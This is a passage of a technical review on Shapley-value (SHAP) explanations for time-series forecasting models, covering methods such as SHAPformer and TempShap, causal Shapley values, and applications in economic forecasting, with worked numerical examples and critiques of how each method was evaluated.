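Villani and colleagues also propose time-consistent SHAP for models without such formulas. The players are whole predictors, but they play a sequence of games. In the first, every value in the input window can be absent. In the next, the oldest time step is known for all predictors and only later values can be absent, and so on. Write $\phi_i(t)$ for predictor $i$'s share when the first $t$ steps are known. The predictor's share for step $t+1$ is then

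$$\phi_i(t)-\phi_i(t+1).$$

For seven predictors and ten time steps, this takes at most 1,280 coalitions, compared with about $10^{21}$ for a game between cells.

A predictor's shares over all the steps add up to $\phi_i(0)$, its share in the ordinary game between whole predictors, so this method avoids the mismatch between cell shares and whole-predictor shares. The shares of all predictors at a single step add up to that step's oldest-first share, so the method also depends on order, as asymmetric Shapley values do.

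The idea comes from economics, where scheduled payments can keep firms from leaving a joint agreement partway through. That justification does not carry over to forecasting, because lags are model inputs and do not decide whether to take part.

Villani and colleagues compared the method with KernelSHAP on a small recurrent network for household electricity use, and the two gave "strikingly different results". Nobody knew the correct attributions for this network, so the comparison cannot show which method is better.

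They also suggest adding up the attributions that a moment receives across every forecast whose input window includes it. In their data, these totals rose when an appliance in a particular room switched on, so summing them is a simple way to find events that influenced many forecasts.

### Explaining an imitation of the forecaster

TsSHAP works with any forecaster, including one that accepts only the raw series. To explain one, Raykar and colleagues

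1. run it on successive stretches of the past and record its forecasts,
2. calculate predictors that people can understand, such as last week's sales, a rolling average or a holiday indicator,
3. train XGBoost to reproduce the recorded forecasts from these predictors, and
4. apply TreeSHAP to the resulting tree ensemble.

The TsSHAP paper tested the method on six forecasters and five datasets. When a forecaster repeated the sales from 52 weeks earlier, TsSHAP correctly attributed most of the forecast to that lag. For a forecaster that repeats the latest value, TsSHAP's imitation of it was off by 2 percent or less on average. The imitation was less accurate for more complex forecasters, which are the ones that most need explaining.

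Raykar and colleagues also altered the series slightly and checked whether changes in the attributions correlated with changes in the forecasts. Averaged over the datasets, the correlation was highest for a moving-average forecaster, at 0.65 for explanations of single forecasts and 0.24 for global explanations. Both are modest, given that this forecaster only averages recent values.

Even trees that reproduce the forecasts perfectly can have different attributions from the original model. The original model might use the load from exactly seven days ago, while the trees use a rolling average that happens to move with it. Both give the same forecasts on real data, like the two thermometer models earlier, but marginal SHAP can divide each forecast differently among the features.

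Zhao and Ma used the same approach to explain an ensemble built by AutoGluon, software that automatically selects and combines forecasting models. Their data were daily sales for 70 departments of Walmart stores. To test the explanations, they added an artificial price variable with a known effect on the outcome and retrained the imitation model. The variable's SHAP values had a correlation of 0.961 with the known effect.

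A high correlation means the SHAP values had the right direction and relative size, but their absolute size could still be wrong. The test also covers only the separate effect of one added variable, as Zhao and Ma acknowledge. It cannot show whether the trees use the original predictors the same way the ensemble does.

When one model is used to explain many series, the attributions can mostly reflect differences in size between the series. If a small department sells 10 items a day and the average over all departments is 1,000, its attributions have to add up to about −990. Zhao and Ma therefore standardize each series before training the imitation model, so that each forecast is compared with that department's own average.

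### Training a model to forecast with missing inputs

SHAPformer is a transformer, a neural network that repeatedly combines its inputs using weighted averages called attention. If a predictor is absent, SHAPformer sets that predictor's attention weight to zero, so later layers receive no information from it. During training, each group of inputs is missing half the time, and the network learns to forecast from whatever remains. SHAPformer therefore avoids both replacement values and imitation.

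The model takes a week of hourly data and forecasts the next week. For real electricity load, the players are the past seven days of load and six outside predictors, such as temperature and holidays. These 13 players form 8,192 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all. The developers call the SHAP values exact because they involve no sampling, but the values still depend on how well the network has learned to forecast from each coalition.

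SHAPformer uses Owen values so that past load doesn't count as seven players against one for temperature. These values first divide the forecast between past load as a whole and each outside predictor, then divide the load's share among the seven days. In the earlier example where the forecast gains 6 megawatts only on a weekday with high load in both of the previous two hours, weekday would get 3 megawatts and each lag 1.5.

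If training minimizes squared error, the best forecast from a coalition is the expected outcome given its values. SHAPformer therefore estimates a form of conditional SHAP. For the series from the previous section, with an autocorrelation of 0.9 and two lags that both equal 2, a perfectly trained SHAPformer would forecast 1.8 from the latest value and 1.62 from the older one alone. It would attribute 0.99 to the latest value and 0.81 to the older one, even though the older value adds nothing once the latest is known.

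SHAPformer's developers argue that its explanations are true to both the model and the data. They are true to the model in the sense that every coalition value is a forecast the network was trained to make. The explanations can still mislead someone who wants to know which inputs affect the complete forecast, as the 0.81 shows.

### SHAPformer's results

To test the explanations, *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* uses 120,000 artificial load series with daily and weekly patterns, holidays, a variable that scales the load up or down, and two irrelevant predictors. The developers obtained reference attributions by applying SHAP to the program that generated the data. They compared SHAPformer with three methods that explain an ordinary transformer:

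| Method | Error in global importance (percentage points) | Error in local attributions | Seconds per explanation, artificial data | Seconds per explanation, real load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 11.09 | 0.063 | 252 | 137 |
| Permutation sampling | 7.98 | 0.056 | 1,124 | 484 |
| WindowSHAP variant | 5.41 | 0.049 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| SHAPformer | 1.64 | 0.016 | 21.9 | 0.6 |

SHAPformer came closest to the reference, but the reference favours its kind of explanation. When the past week's load was present, the developers held fixed the calendar information that could be inferred from it. The reference values therefore respect dependence between predictors, as conditional SHAP does, while the competing methods mostly ignore it and also explained a different network. The test shows that SHAPformer learned the dependencies in the data well, but not that the other methods described their own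 model wrongly.

SHAPformer underestimated the importance of the month, whose effect was small compared with the noise, but it gave the two irrelevant predictors almost no importance.

On real load data from TransnetBW for 2015 to 2019, SHAPformer had a root mean squared error of 265.9 megawatts, compared with 263.1 for the ordinary transformer. It also took 3.5 hours to train, compared with about 16 minutes. On electricity prices, a dataset added after the December 2025 preprint, SHAPformer was more accurate than the ordinary transformer, with an error of €33.00 per megawatt-hour instead of €35.79.

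For the load forecasts, SHAPformer ranked past load first, followed by the day of the week and the hour. Precipitation had almost no importance. The methods applied to the ordinary transformer gave much more credit to the hour and the day of the week. Last week's load already contains the daily and weekly patterns, so a model can get them from either past load or the calendar features. The network and the value function both differ, so the comparison cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from each.

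In the explanation of a forecast starting on 17 December 2019, the month strongly lowered predicted demand, while the holiday variable raised it on ordinary weekdays. The network had apparently learned to predict low demand in December and to raise that prediction on working days. A grid operator who saw only the positive holiday attribution might think the model had the sign wrong.

SHAPformer's importance scores for load also varied more between training runs, by 1.6 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 to 0.75 for the other SHAP methods. The method slows down quickly as players are added, because each additional player doubles the number of coalitions. On the artificial data, which had one more predictor, SHAPformer was slower than the WindowSHAP variant.

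### Dividing accuracy among lags

Cardenas and colleagues measure how much each lag contributes to accuracy over a whole test period. Write $\hat f_t(S)$ for the forecast when only the lags in $S$ are present, and $\hat f_t(\bar y)$ for the forecast when every lag equals the training average. A coalition's value is the average reduction in squared error over $n$ test observations:

$$v(S)=\frac1n\sum_t\Big[\big(\hat f_t(\bar y)-y_t\big)^2-\big(\hat f_t(S)-y_t\big)^2\Big].$$

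The partial autorelevance function is each lag's Shapley value divided by the total, so that the shares add up to 1. A simpler version, the autorelevance function, measures how much the error rises when each lag is replaced on its own.

Filling absent lags with the model's own forecasts can also give credit to a lag the model doesn't use. For the model that repeats the latest value, if two lags both equal 2, either lag alone gives the same forecast as both together, so each gets half the credit.

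In one simulation, the outcome depended nonlinearly on lags 1, 12 and 13, and the relationship changed with the sign of lag 12. The measure identified these three lags for a neural network and, less clearly, for a linear model. On monthly airline passenger numbers, a classical seasonal model and a neural network both relied on the same three lags, but the network also gave weight to lag 9. Cardenas and colleagues say the network forecast less accurately, but they report a lower test error for it (0.510 compared with 0.572). The weight on lag 9 may therefore reflect how the network forecasts rather than a flaw in the explanation.

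### TempShap and the error of each forecast

TempShap, which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, divides accuracy among cells for each forecast and each horizon separately. A coalition's value is the negative squared error,

$$v(S)=-\big(y-\hat y_S\big)^2,$$

where $\hat y_S$ is the forecast with every absent cell at its predictor's training average. A positive share means that a cell reduced the error, and a negative share means that it increased the error. Because the formula contains the outcome $y$, TempShap can explain yesterday's error but not tomorrow's forecast.

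For a linear forecaster, the shares have a simple form. Let $q_c$ be the amount by which the forecast changes when cell $c$ is restored, $e_0$ the error with all cells absent and $e_1$ the error of the full forecast. Expanding the square gives cell $c$ a share of

$$q_c\,(e_0+e_1).$$

Suppose actual demand is 1,300 megawatts. With every cell at its average, the forecast is 1,000, so $e_0=300$. The full forecast is 1,260, so $e_1=40$. A cell that raises the forecast by 100 megawatts gets a share of 34,000 squared megawatts, and one that lowers it by 20 gets −6,800. The shares add up to $300^2-40^2=88{,}400$.

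Zhao and colleagues average the absolute shares to show when each predictor mattered and how its influence changed with the horizon. Taking absolute values removes the distinction between cells that reduce the error and cells that increase it. A cell that reduces the error on half the days and increases it equally on the others would look important, although it has no net effect on accuracy. In the linear case, every cell's share is its effect on the forecast times the same number, so the averages mostly reflect how far each cell moves the forecast. Consistent with this, when they divided the forecast instead of the error among the cells, the centre of the main predictor's influence moved by at most 0.3 time steps.

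### What planted signals can test

Zhao and colleagues first tested TempShap on artificial data with signals at known places. In one test, the signals were centred at steps 9.5 and 17.5, and TempShap put the centres at 9.7 and 17.0. In another, the signal weakened by 15 percent with each further step of the horizon, and TempShap's estimates followed the decline. For a small model with 12 cells, they could calculate the exact Shapley values. The exact and sampled values both gave a centre of 2.54, compared with the planted centre of 2.5.

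These tests can reveal a method that credits the wrong inputs or software that mixes up time steps. But the signals were easy to locate because the values at different time steps were independent, so only the planted steps contained any information about the outcome. In a real load series, the hours on either side would contain nearly as much information, and marginal and conditional methods would divide the credit differently, which these tests don't examine.

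SHAP explains what a model uses, which may differ from the signal planted in the data. If a network learns to use a neighbouring hour instead of the planted one, an accurate explanation of the network will fail the test. A separate check of the network, such as changing the planted values and observing its forecasts, can show whether it uses them.

On real data, the results were much less sharp. Zhao and colleagues trained three models each on weather in Jena, the oil temperature of an electrical transformer and daily exchange rates. The models were an LSTM, a transformer network and DLinear, which sums separate linear forecasts of the trend and the remainder. Most of the influence profiles were nearly flat. Their centres ranged from 11.4 to 14.3, and a flat profile over 24 steps has a centre of 11.5. No type of model consistently relied on more recent data than the others.

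### Two copies of the same signal

Another test examined redundant predictors. Two of the eight predictors were noisy copies of the signal that drove the outcome, and the other six were pure noise. Zhao and colleagues compared the credit each method gave the pair with the pair's joint value, which is the accuracy lost when both copies are absent. Leave-one-out credits a cell with the accuracy lost when only that cell is absent.

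| Correlation between the copies | Credit from TempShap | Credit from leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 109% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 72% | 84% |

The first row can be illustrated with a linear model that averages two exact copies of a signal. The outcome equals the signal, which has variance 1, so the model has no error when both copies are present. If one copy is absent, the forecast is half the signal and the mean squared error is 0.25. If both are absent, the error is 1. Leave-one-out assigns 0.25 to each copy, so the pair receives only half of its joint value. In the Shapley calculation, a copy reduces the error by 0.75 if it joins first and by 0.25 if it joins second. Each copy therefore receives the average, 0.5, and the pair receives its full joint value of 1.

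At a correlation of 0.20, the results varied so much between runs that the two methods were indistinguishable. The standard deviation was 47 percentage points for TempShap and 32 for leave-one-out.

The 104 percent is only modest evidence for the method. If the network ignored the noise predictors completely, they would get no credit, and local accuracy would require the pair to get exactly 100 percent. The test shows that one-at-a-time scores can miss half the value of redundant inputs, but it doesn't establish whether the division of credit between the two copies is useful.

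Zhao and colleagues then repeated the test with the eight whole predictors as players, so they could calculate Shapley values exactly from all 256 coalitions. The two copies now received 347 percent of their joint value (standard deviation 124 percentage points), divided unevenly between them.

The total to be divided is the same in both games, because it depends only on the forecasts with all inputs present and all absent. The pair's extra credit must therefore come from the noise predictors. In the whole-predictor game, each noise predictor joins between the two copies in a third of all orders. At that point, one copy's entire history is flat while the other moves normally, which almost never happens in data with a correlation of 0.98. The network may then respond erratically to noise. In the cell game, a coalition usually contains parts of both histories, so such extreme inputs are rare.

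Zhao and colleagues name the different coalitions and the unrealistic inputs as possible causes but did not test them separately. Calculating the shares exactly did not make the result more plausible.

### Deleting the most important cells

In a deletion test, the researcher removes inputs in order of importance and measures how quickly the forecasts get worse. Zhao and colleagues ranked cells on 24 test examples, then deleted them in steps of 10 percent on 24 others, replacing deleted values with averages. Their score gives more weight to early losses of accuracy. It is 1 if the first deletion removes the model's entire advantage over a forecast with every cell deleted. It can exceed 1 if the remaining cells make the forecasts worse than they would be with every cell deleted.

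| Data and model | TempShap, signed shares | TempShap, absolute shares | PAX-TS | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, LSTM | 1.12 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Weather, transformer | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Weather, DLinear | 1.95 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Oil temperature, LSTM | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Oil temperature, transformer | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Oil temperature, DLinear | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
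| Exchange rates, LSTM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Exchange rates, transformer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Exchange rates, DLinear | 1.82 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The signed ranking beat leave-one-out in 26 of 27 runs and beat PAX-TS in 24. The runs are three training runs for each of nine combinations, so they are not 27 independent tests. The differences on the oil temperature data were tiny, probably because one predictor dominated.

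Much of TempShap's advantage over PAX-TS depends on the signs of its shares. With absolute shares, it beat PAX-TS in only 14 runs. With signed shares, the test first deletes the cells that reduce the error and leaves those that increase it, so the forecast can become worse than one based on averages alone. The test therefore partly rewards a ranking for leaving harmful inputs in place, rather than for identifying the inputs that move the forecast most.

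The deletion test also uses the same replacement values as TempShap, the method it evaluates. TempShap sets absent cells to their averages in the forecasts from which it calculates its shares, and the test sets deleted cells to those same averages when it measures accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the same rankings with a different replacement, filling each deleted cell with its expected value given the remaining cells, using a normal distribution fitted to the training data. With this replacement, the signed ranking beat PAX-TS in 3 of 27 runs and leave-one-out in 11. The ranking by absolute shares had the best median score. The filling method worked poorly for some of the oil temperature data, but even without those data the signed ranking beat leave-one-out in only 5 of 18 runs.

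One likely reason is that neighbouring cells can largely replace a deleted one when the filling method uses their values. Zhao and colleagues do not identify the cause. Which test is more relevant depends on how a forecasting system handles missing readings. If it inserts long-run averages, the first result applies. If it estimates a missing reading from the surrounding hours, the second test is closer to what would happen, and TempShap's signed ranking has no advantage in that test.

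## Whether SHAP values identify the real drivers of an outcome

Suppose shops order more ice cream when they expect hot weather. For each degree above average, orders rise by 10 tonnes from a usual 200, and the next day's electricity demand rises by 30 megawatts from a usual 1,000. A forecaster without weather data could then forecast demand from the orders, $O$:

$$f(O)=1000+3(O-200).$$

Before a day that is 8 degrees hotter than average, shops order 280 tonnes from a wholesaler. The model forecasts electricity demand of 1,240 megawatts, and the orders get a SHAP value of +240 megawatts. That value describes the model correctly. The orders also make the forecasts accurate, so shuffling them would raise the error. But they do not drive demand. If a strike at the wholesaler cut orders to zero, the model would forecast 400 megawatts, while demand would still be 1,240 megawatts.

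Economists call a series like this a leading indicator. The orders come before the demand, but both respond to the same heat.

A real cause can have a SHAP value of zero. Suppose heat raises demand only through air conditioning, and the model includes both temperature and the number of air conditioners running. The model can then predict demand without using temperature, in which case temperature's marginal SHAP value is zero every day.

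### What a causal reading has to assume

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, worked out when a model's response to a predictor reveals a cause. They switch a yes-or-no predictor from 0 to 1, leave the other inputs alone, and average the change in the prediction over the data. They prove that this average is nonzero exactly when the predictor is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that

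- a causal graph without loops generated the data, and variables are independent only where the graph implies it,
- the model reproduces the outcome's conditional probabilities exactly,
- the data include every relevant variable, and
- no predictor is an effect of the outcome.

The second condition can hold only approximately for a model trained on limited data. The third fails in the ice cream example, where the temperature is missing. Lags meet the last condition because they precede the outcome.

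When a cause is unmeasured, Cheng and colleagues accept a proxy, meaning a measured effect of that cause, as a substitute. They call the ice cream orders a proxy. Using a proxy is reasonable for judging whether a model relies on something sensible, but not for deciding what to change in the world. Cheng and colleagues consider a causal reading impossible if an unmeasured direct cause has neither a cause nor an effect among the predictors.

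A proxy can also make other predictors look like causes. Suppose the wholesaler offers discounts on random days, and each discount adds 50 tonnes to the orders. The best forecast is then

$$f(O,D)=1000+3(O-200)-150D,$$

where $D$ is 1 on discount days. The model subtracts 150 megawatts because a discount accounts for some of the orders, which leaves less for heat to explain. If discounts run half the time, each discount day gets a SHAP value of −75 megawatts for the discount, as if cheap ice cream saved electricity. Cheng and colleagues show how to catch this kind of error: the discount on its own is independent of demand, so it cannot be a cause. The check does not catch every false cause, though they found the remaining cases to be rare in their experiments.

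Their theorem is about changing one model input, not about SHAP values. But in a linear model, the marginal SHAP value uses the same coefficient, so reading it as evidence of a cause requires the same assumptions.

### Causal Shapley values

Another approach is to build causal knowledge into the value function. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define a coalition's value as the expected forecast after somebody sets its predictors to their current values in the real world:

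$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big].$$

Janzing and colleagues used the same notation for setting some of a model's inputs, which leaves the other inputs unchanged. In Heskes and colleagues' version, setting a predictor also changes everything it affects in the real world.

Suppose a demand model adds 3 megawatts per degree and does not use the season. The average temperature is 12 °C over the year and 20 °C in summer, and today is a summer day at 24 °C, so the forecast is 36 megawatts above average. Knowing only that it is summer raises the expected forecast by 24 megawatts, because summer makes the weather warmer. Once the temperature is known, the season adds nothing. The season's causal Shapley value is therefore $\tfrac12\cdot24+\tfrac12(36-36)=12$ megawatts.

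Now replace the season with a reading from a second weather station, which also implies an expected local temperature of 20 °C. The statistical relationship is the same, but heating the second thermometer would not warm the air at the first. The shares, in megawatts, are:

| Method | Season | Temperature | Second station | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Conditional | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
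| Asymmetric conditional | 24 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Causal | 12 | 24 | 0 | 36 |
| Asymmetric causal | 24 | 12 | 0 | 36 |

Only the two causal methods both credit the season for its effect on temperature and give the second station nothing. The asymmetric versions credit the season with its whole effect because it comes first in every ordering. They treat the two stations equally because neither affects the other.

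Heskes and colleagues also split each share into a direct and an indirect effect. When a predictor joins, its direct effect is the change in the expected forecast from entering its value in the model while the absent predictors keep their previous distribution. Its indirect effect is the further change from shifting that distribution. Marginal SHAP can show only direct effects, and the season's 12 megawatts are entirely indirect. Suppose the model also added 10 megawatts on summer days, which make up a quarter of the year. The average forecast would already include 2.5 of those megawatts, so the season would get 7.5 direct and 12 indirect megawatts.

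The method requires the forecaster to supply at least a partial causal order. For predictors with the same place in that order, the forecaster must also say whether they are correlated because they affect each other or because something else affects them all. The forecaster cannot determine this from the data. Heskes and colleagues constructed four causal structures that produce the same distribution of predictors but need different explanations.

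One test of causal Shapley values used a tree ensemble that predicted daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals respectively. Marginal Shapley values explained the two predictions almost identically, mainly by temperature. Causal values also gave credit to the season, so they distinguished a cool October day from a mild December one. Asymmetric values gave most of the weight to the season.

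Rozenfeld supports using causal information in Shapley values, arguing that hidden assumptions otherwise take its place. Kumar and colleagues had earlier seen the strong dependence of such explanations on the user's existing beliefs about the causal order as a significant limitation. Stating an assumption makes it easier to criticize, but the attribution cannot be better evidence about causes than the order the user supplied.

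Even with a correct causal order, causal Shapley values describe how predictors affect the forecast rather than the outcome itself. If we add temperature to the explanation of the ice cream model, with the correct information that heat raises orders, temperature gets 120 of the 240 megawatts and orders get the other 120, although orders have no effect on demand. Heskes and colleagues write that each contribution aims to estimate a predictor's total effect on the target, but this works only if the model responds to its inputs in the same way as the outcome does.

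### A simulation with known coefficients

Simulated data can test whether explanations find the real drivers of an outcome, because the drivers are known in advance. Cickovic and Serafino ran such a test in *Explainability in machine learning*, published on the Bank of England's staff blog in June 2026. They generated two datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 predictors, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the predictors plus noise. The predictors were independent in one dataset. In the other, their median absolute correlation was about 0.20, with a few much stronger correlations.

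They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each dataset. They explained every model with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one predictor varies. They then compared each method's ranking of the predictors with the ranking by true coefficients, and repeated everything 500 times.

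The rank agreement was close to 1 with independent predictors, but the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when predictors were correlated, and the agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three strongest true drivers dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that feature attribution methods perform poorly when predictors are correlated.

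The test measures the model's errors and the explanation's errors together, so the results don't establish that the explanations are inaccurate. A random forest trained on correlated predictors may rely on the wrong ones, and an accurate explanation of that forest will then disagree with the true coefficients.

The linear regression should help to separate them, because theory predicts what SHAP should return. By the linear formula, a predictor's average absolute marginal SHAP value is

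$$|\hat\beta_j|\cdot\mathbb{E}\big|X_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j]\big|.$$

The formula for marginal SHAP values in a linear model does not include the correlations between predictors. If all predictors have the same distribution, marginal SHAP, permutation importance and the slopes of the partial dependence plots all rank them by the size of their estimated coefficients. Any disagreement with the true ranking must then come from errors in those estimates.

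With 50,000 rows, those errors should be small. For a predictor with a standard deviation of 1 and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of a coefficient is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{50{,}000\,(1-R_j^2)}},$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of the predictor's variance that the other 49 can explain. This is $0.0045\sigma$ for independent predictors and only $0.0063\sigma$ if the others explain half the variance. Noise that leaves the ranking almost perfect in the first case should do little more damage in the second.

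The standard error could be much larger if some predictors were almost redundant. At $R_j^2=0.99$ it is ten times as large as with independent predictors. A median correlation of 0.20 does not rule out such redundancy. If one predictor is the sum of 25 independent ones with equal variance, its correlation with each is 0.20, but together they determine it completely.

Cickovic and Serafino do not say how redundant the predictors were, how much noise they added, how they scaled the predictors or how accurate the models were. They also don't say whether they used marginal or conditional SHAP. Conditional SHAP would spread credit among correlated predictors even if the model had learned the true formula. Their post has a separate boxplot for each model, but they discuss only the typical range, so they don't explain why a well-estimated linear regression would do badly, if it did.

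Applying the same explanation methods to the true formula would separate errors caused by the methods from errors caused by the random forest. If marginal SHAP ranked the predictors correctly for the formula but not for the forest, the ranking error would come from the forest.

The source of the error makes little difference to somebody who has already trained a forest on correlated data and wants to know what drives the outcome. The simulation is a good reason not to assume that the forest's top ten predictors are the top ten real drivers. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated predictors, reporting attributions for whole groups, and testing how the model's output changes in "what if" scenarios. These scenarios avoid the problem of dividing credit, but they still describe the model, which can be wrong, as the ice cream model would be in the strike scenario.

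### What economists read into their forecasts

In economics, nobody knows the true coefficients, and people are strongly tempted to read forecasts causally. Goulet Coulombe (2022) said at the Bank of England, in *A Meditation on An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow*, that decision makers arguably care more about the interpretation of a forecast than about the forecast itself.

Those slides discuss *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting* (Buckmann and Joseph, 2022), which used monthly data from 1959 to 2019 to forecast the yearly change in the US unemployment rate 12 months ahead. The predictors were the past change in unemployment and nine other economic series, such as industrial production and the S&P 500 share index. For 359 forecasts from 1990 onwards, gradient boosting had a mean absolute error of 0.559 percentage points, compared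 with 0.608 for a simple model that uses only past unemployment and 0.648 for ordinary linear regression.

They then calculated Shapley values for each forecast and added a statistical test, the Shapley regression, from Joseph's *Shapley regressions* (2019). It regresses the actual outcome on the Shapley values of the forecasts:

$$y_t=b_0+\sum_k b_k\,\phi_k(x_t)+\varepsilon_t .$$

A coefficient $b_k$ of 1 means that the predictor's contributions had the right size on average, given the other contributions. A coefficient above 1 means that they were too small, and a negative one means that they pointed in the wrong direction. The test asks whether the data rule out a coefficient of zero or less. For gradient boosting, some of the results were:

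| Predictor | Share of absolute Shapley values | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 21.7% | 1.13 | below 0.001 |
| S&P 500 | 19.1% | 0.94 | below 0.001 |
| Three-month Treasury bill | 6.2% | 4.27 | below 0.001 |
| Personal income | 4.0% | −0.39 | 0.68 |
| M2 money supply | 1.6% | −8.47 | 1.00 |

The table shows whether a predictor's contributions were associated with the actual changes in unemployment, which SHAP values alone cannot show. However, neighbouring observations overlap by 11 months, so the 359 forecasts provide far fewer than 359 independent observations, and the standard errors have to allow for this.

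A variable can have a significant coefficient without causing the outcome. In the ice cream example, the Shapley regression would give the orders a coefficient of 1 and a tiny p-value. Share prices may be a similar case. Investors sell when they expect a recession, so prices can fall before unemployment rises even if the fall itself causes few job losses. In Buckmann and Joseph's models, large falls in share prices raised the unemployment forecast a lot, while large gains lowered it only slightly. Buckmann and Joseph call such curves "not causal" but see them as possible starting points for research with structural models, which make explicit assumptions about how the economy works.

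Another reason for caution comes from their results when they retrained the models on 97 series instead of ten. The random forest's error fell from 0.58 to 0.55 and the neural network's from 0.59 to 0.57. But the correlation between the two models' importance scores was now only 0.70, and the shapes of the individual effects no longer matched across the models. At most one of two conflicting accounts of the economy can be correct, and the models' similar accuracy doesn't show which. In the journal version, Buckmann and Joseph (2023) conclude that a small set of predictors chosen by experts offers the best compromise between accuracy and interpretability.

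Attributions can even depend on when the statistics office published the data. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) compares random forests for inflation trained on the figures available at the time with forests trained on later, revised figures. Two of the predictors measure consumer price inflation in different ways, as CPI and PCE inflation. Their SHAP importance scores on new data were:

| Predictor | Original figures | Revised figures |
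|---|---|---|
| CPI inflation | 0.834 | 0.223 |
| PCE inflation | 0.039 | 0.778 |
| Sum | 0.873 | 1.001 |

After the data revision, the SHAP importance of PCE inflation was 20 times as large, although revising statistics cannot change what drove inflation. Most of the credit moved from the other inflation measure to PCE inflation, and their combined importance changed much less. An analyst who grouped the two measures as "recent inflation" would have reported nearly the same result both times.

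*Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) uses SHAP to recover an "implied nonlinear Phillips curve" for Canada. The Phillips curve is the relationship between unemployment and inflation. A plot of unemployment's SHAP values shows how the model's inflation forecast varies with unemployment, but it doesn't necessarily show what would happen if policy changed unemployment. Suppose low unemployment does raise inflation, but the central bank always raises interest rates early enough to prevent it. The data would then show little connection between the two, and the SHAP plot would be flat even though the causal effect was strong.

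Some researchers build economic theory into a model before explaining its forecasts. In *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, Buckmann and Potjagailo divide a model into blocks and force its responses to have the signs that theory predicts, to separate supply from demand effects on inflation. This makes the contributions easier to interpret, but the labels "supply" and "demand" come from the imposed signs, so good forecasts alone do not confirm them.

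### Contributions to forecasts and to accuracy

A narrower question is whether the predictors that move a model's forecasts also make them more accurate. *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* (Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to compare both effects when the model is refitted as new data arrive. Economists usually forecast this way, and each forecast may come from a slightly different model.

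TS-Shapley-VI measures how important a predictor is for the predictions on the training data across the sequence of fitted models. The performance-based Shapley value divides the error on new data among the predictors, as other loss-based attributions do, and works with any loss function. A "model accordance score" compares how the two measures rank the predictors.

Ranking predictors by SHAP value can give a different order from ranking them by how much they reduce forecast error, because relationships change. Suppose a standardised oil price had an effect of +2 on inflation in the training years but −1 afterwards, and the model keeps using +2. Including the oil price lowers the mean squared error by 4 in the training data and raises it by 8 afterwards, but its average absolute SHAP value is about 1.6 in both periods.

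Borup and colleagues applied the measures to forecasts of US inflation from several machine learning models with many predictors. In the first version of the paper, they reported important differences between the predictors' importance in the training data and their contributions to accuracy on new data. A chart of SHAP values from the training period is therefore weak evidence of which predictors help a forecaster, let alone which ones cause the outcome.

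*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) applies the accuracy approach to five groups of predictors, including one for the time of year. Five groups form only 32 coalitions, so sampling is unnecessary. Each group's share is its contribution, in percentage points, to the improvement in mean absolute error over a benchmark. The groups correspond to concepts from the theory of how firms set prices, which makes the shares easier to discuss. However, the shares still measure predictive value, not the effect of changing how firms set prices.

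### When a small SHAP value justifies dropping a predictor

Researchers often average each predictor's absolute SHAP values and discard the predictors with the lowest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that discarding a predictor can be a mistake even if its marginal SHAP value is exactly zero for every observation.

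Their counterexample has two predictors whose values lie on a ring. A smaller one uses temperature and a flag that marks mild days. Half of all days are mild, a quarter are cool and a quarter are hot. A model makes these forecasts, in megawatts:

| | Without flag | With flag |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | 60 | 100 (never occurs) |
| Mild | 70 (never occurs) | 70 |
| Hot | 80 | 40 (never occurs) |

The average forecast is 70 megawatts. On a hot day with no flag, the expected forecast given only the temperature is $(80+40)/2=60$, which is 10 below average. Given only that there is no flag, it is 70, and adding the temperature raises it by 10 to 80. Temperature's SHAP value is therefore $\tfrac12(-10)+\tfrac12(10)=0$. It is also zero on cool and mild days. Yet the model's forecasts for cool and hot days differ by 20 megawatts, a difference it could not produce without temperature.

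The value is zero because marginal SHAP runs the model on impossible combinations, whose outputs happen to cancel the real effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose explaining those combinations too. They shuffle every column of the data independently, then use the shuffled rows both as background data and as the inputs to explain. In the example, temperature gets a SHAP value of ±20 megawatts on cool and hot days with a flag, which make up a quarter of the shuffled rows, so its average absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to 5 megawatts.

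They prove that if a predictor's SHAP value is zero for every such combination, the model's output does not depend on that predictor. They also give a bound for small but nonzero values when the model's output is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If there are $d$ predictors and the predictor's average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, some function that ignores the predictor matches the model with a mean squared difference below $d^2\varepsilon$. A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for its sampling error, even if its estimates aren't close to the true SHAP values.

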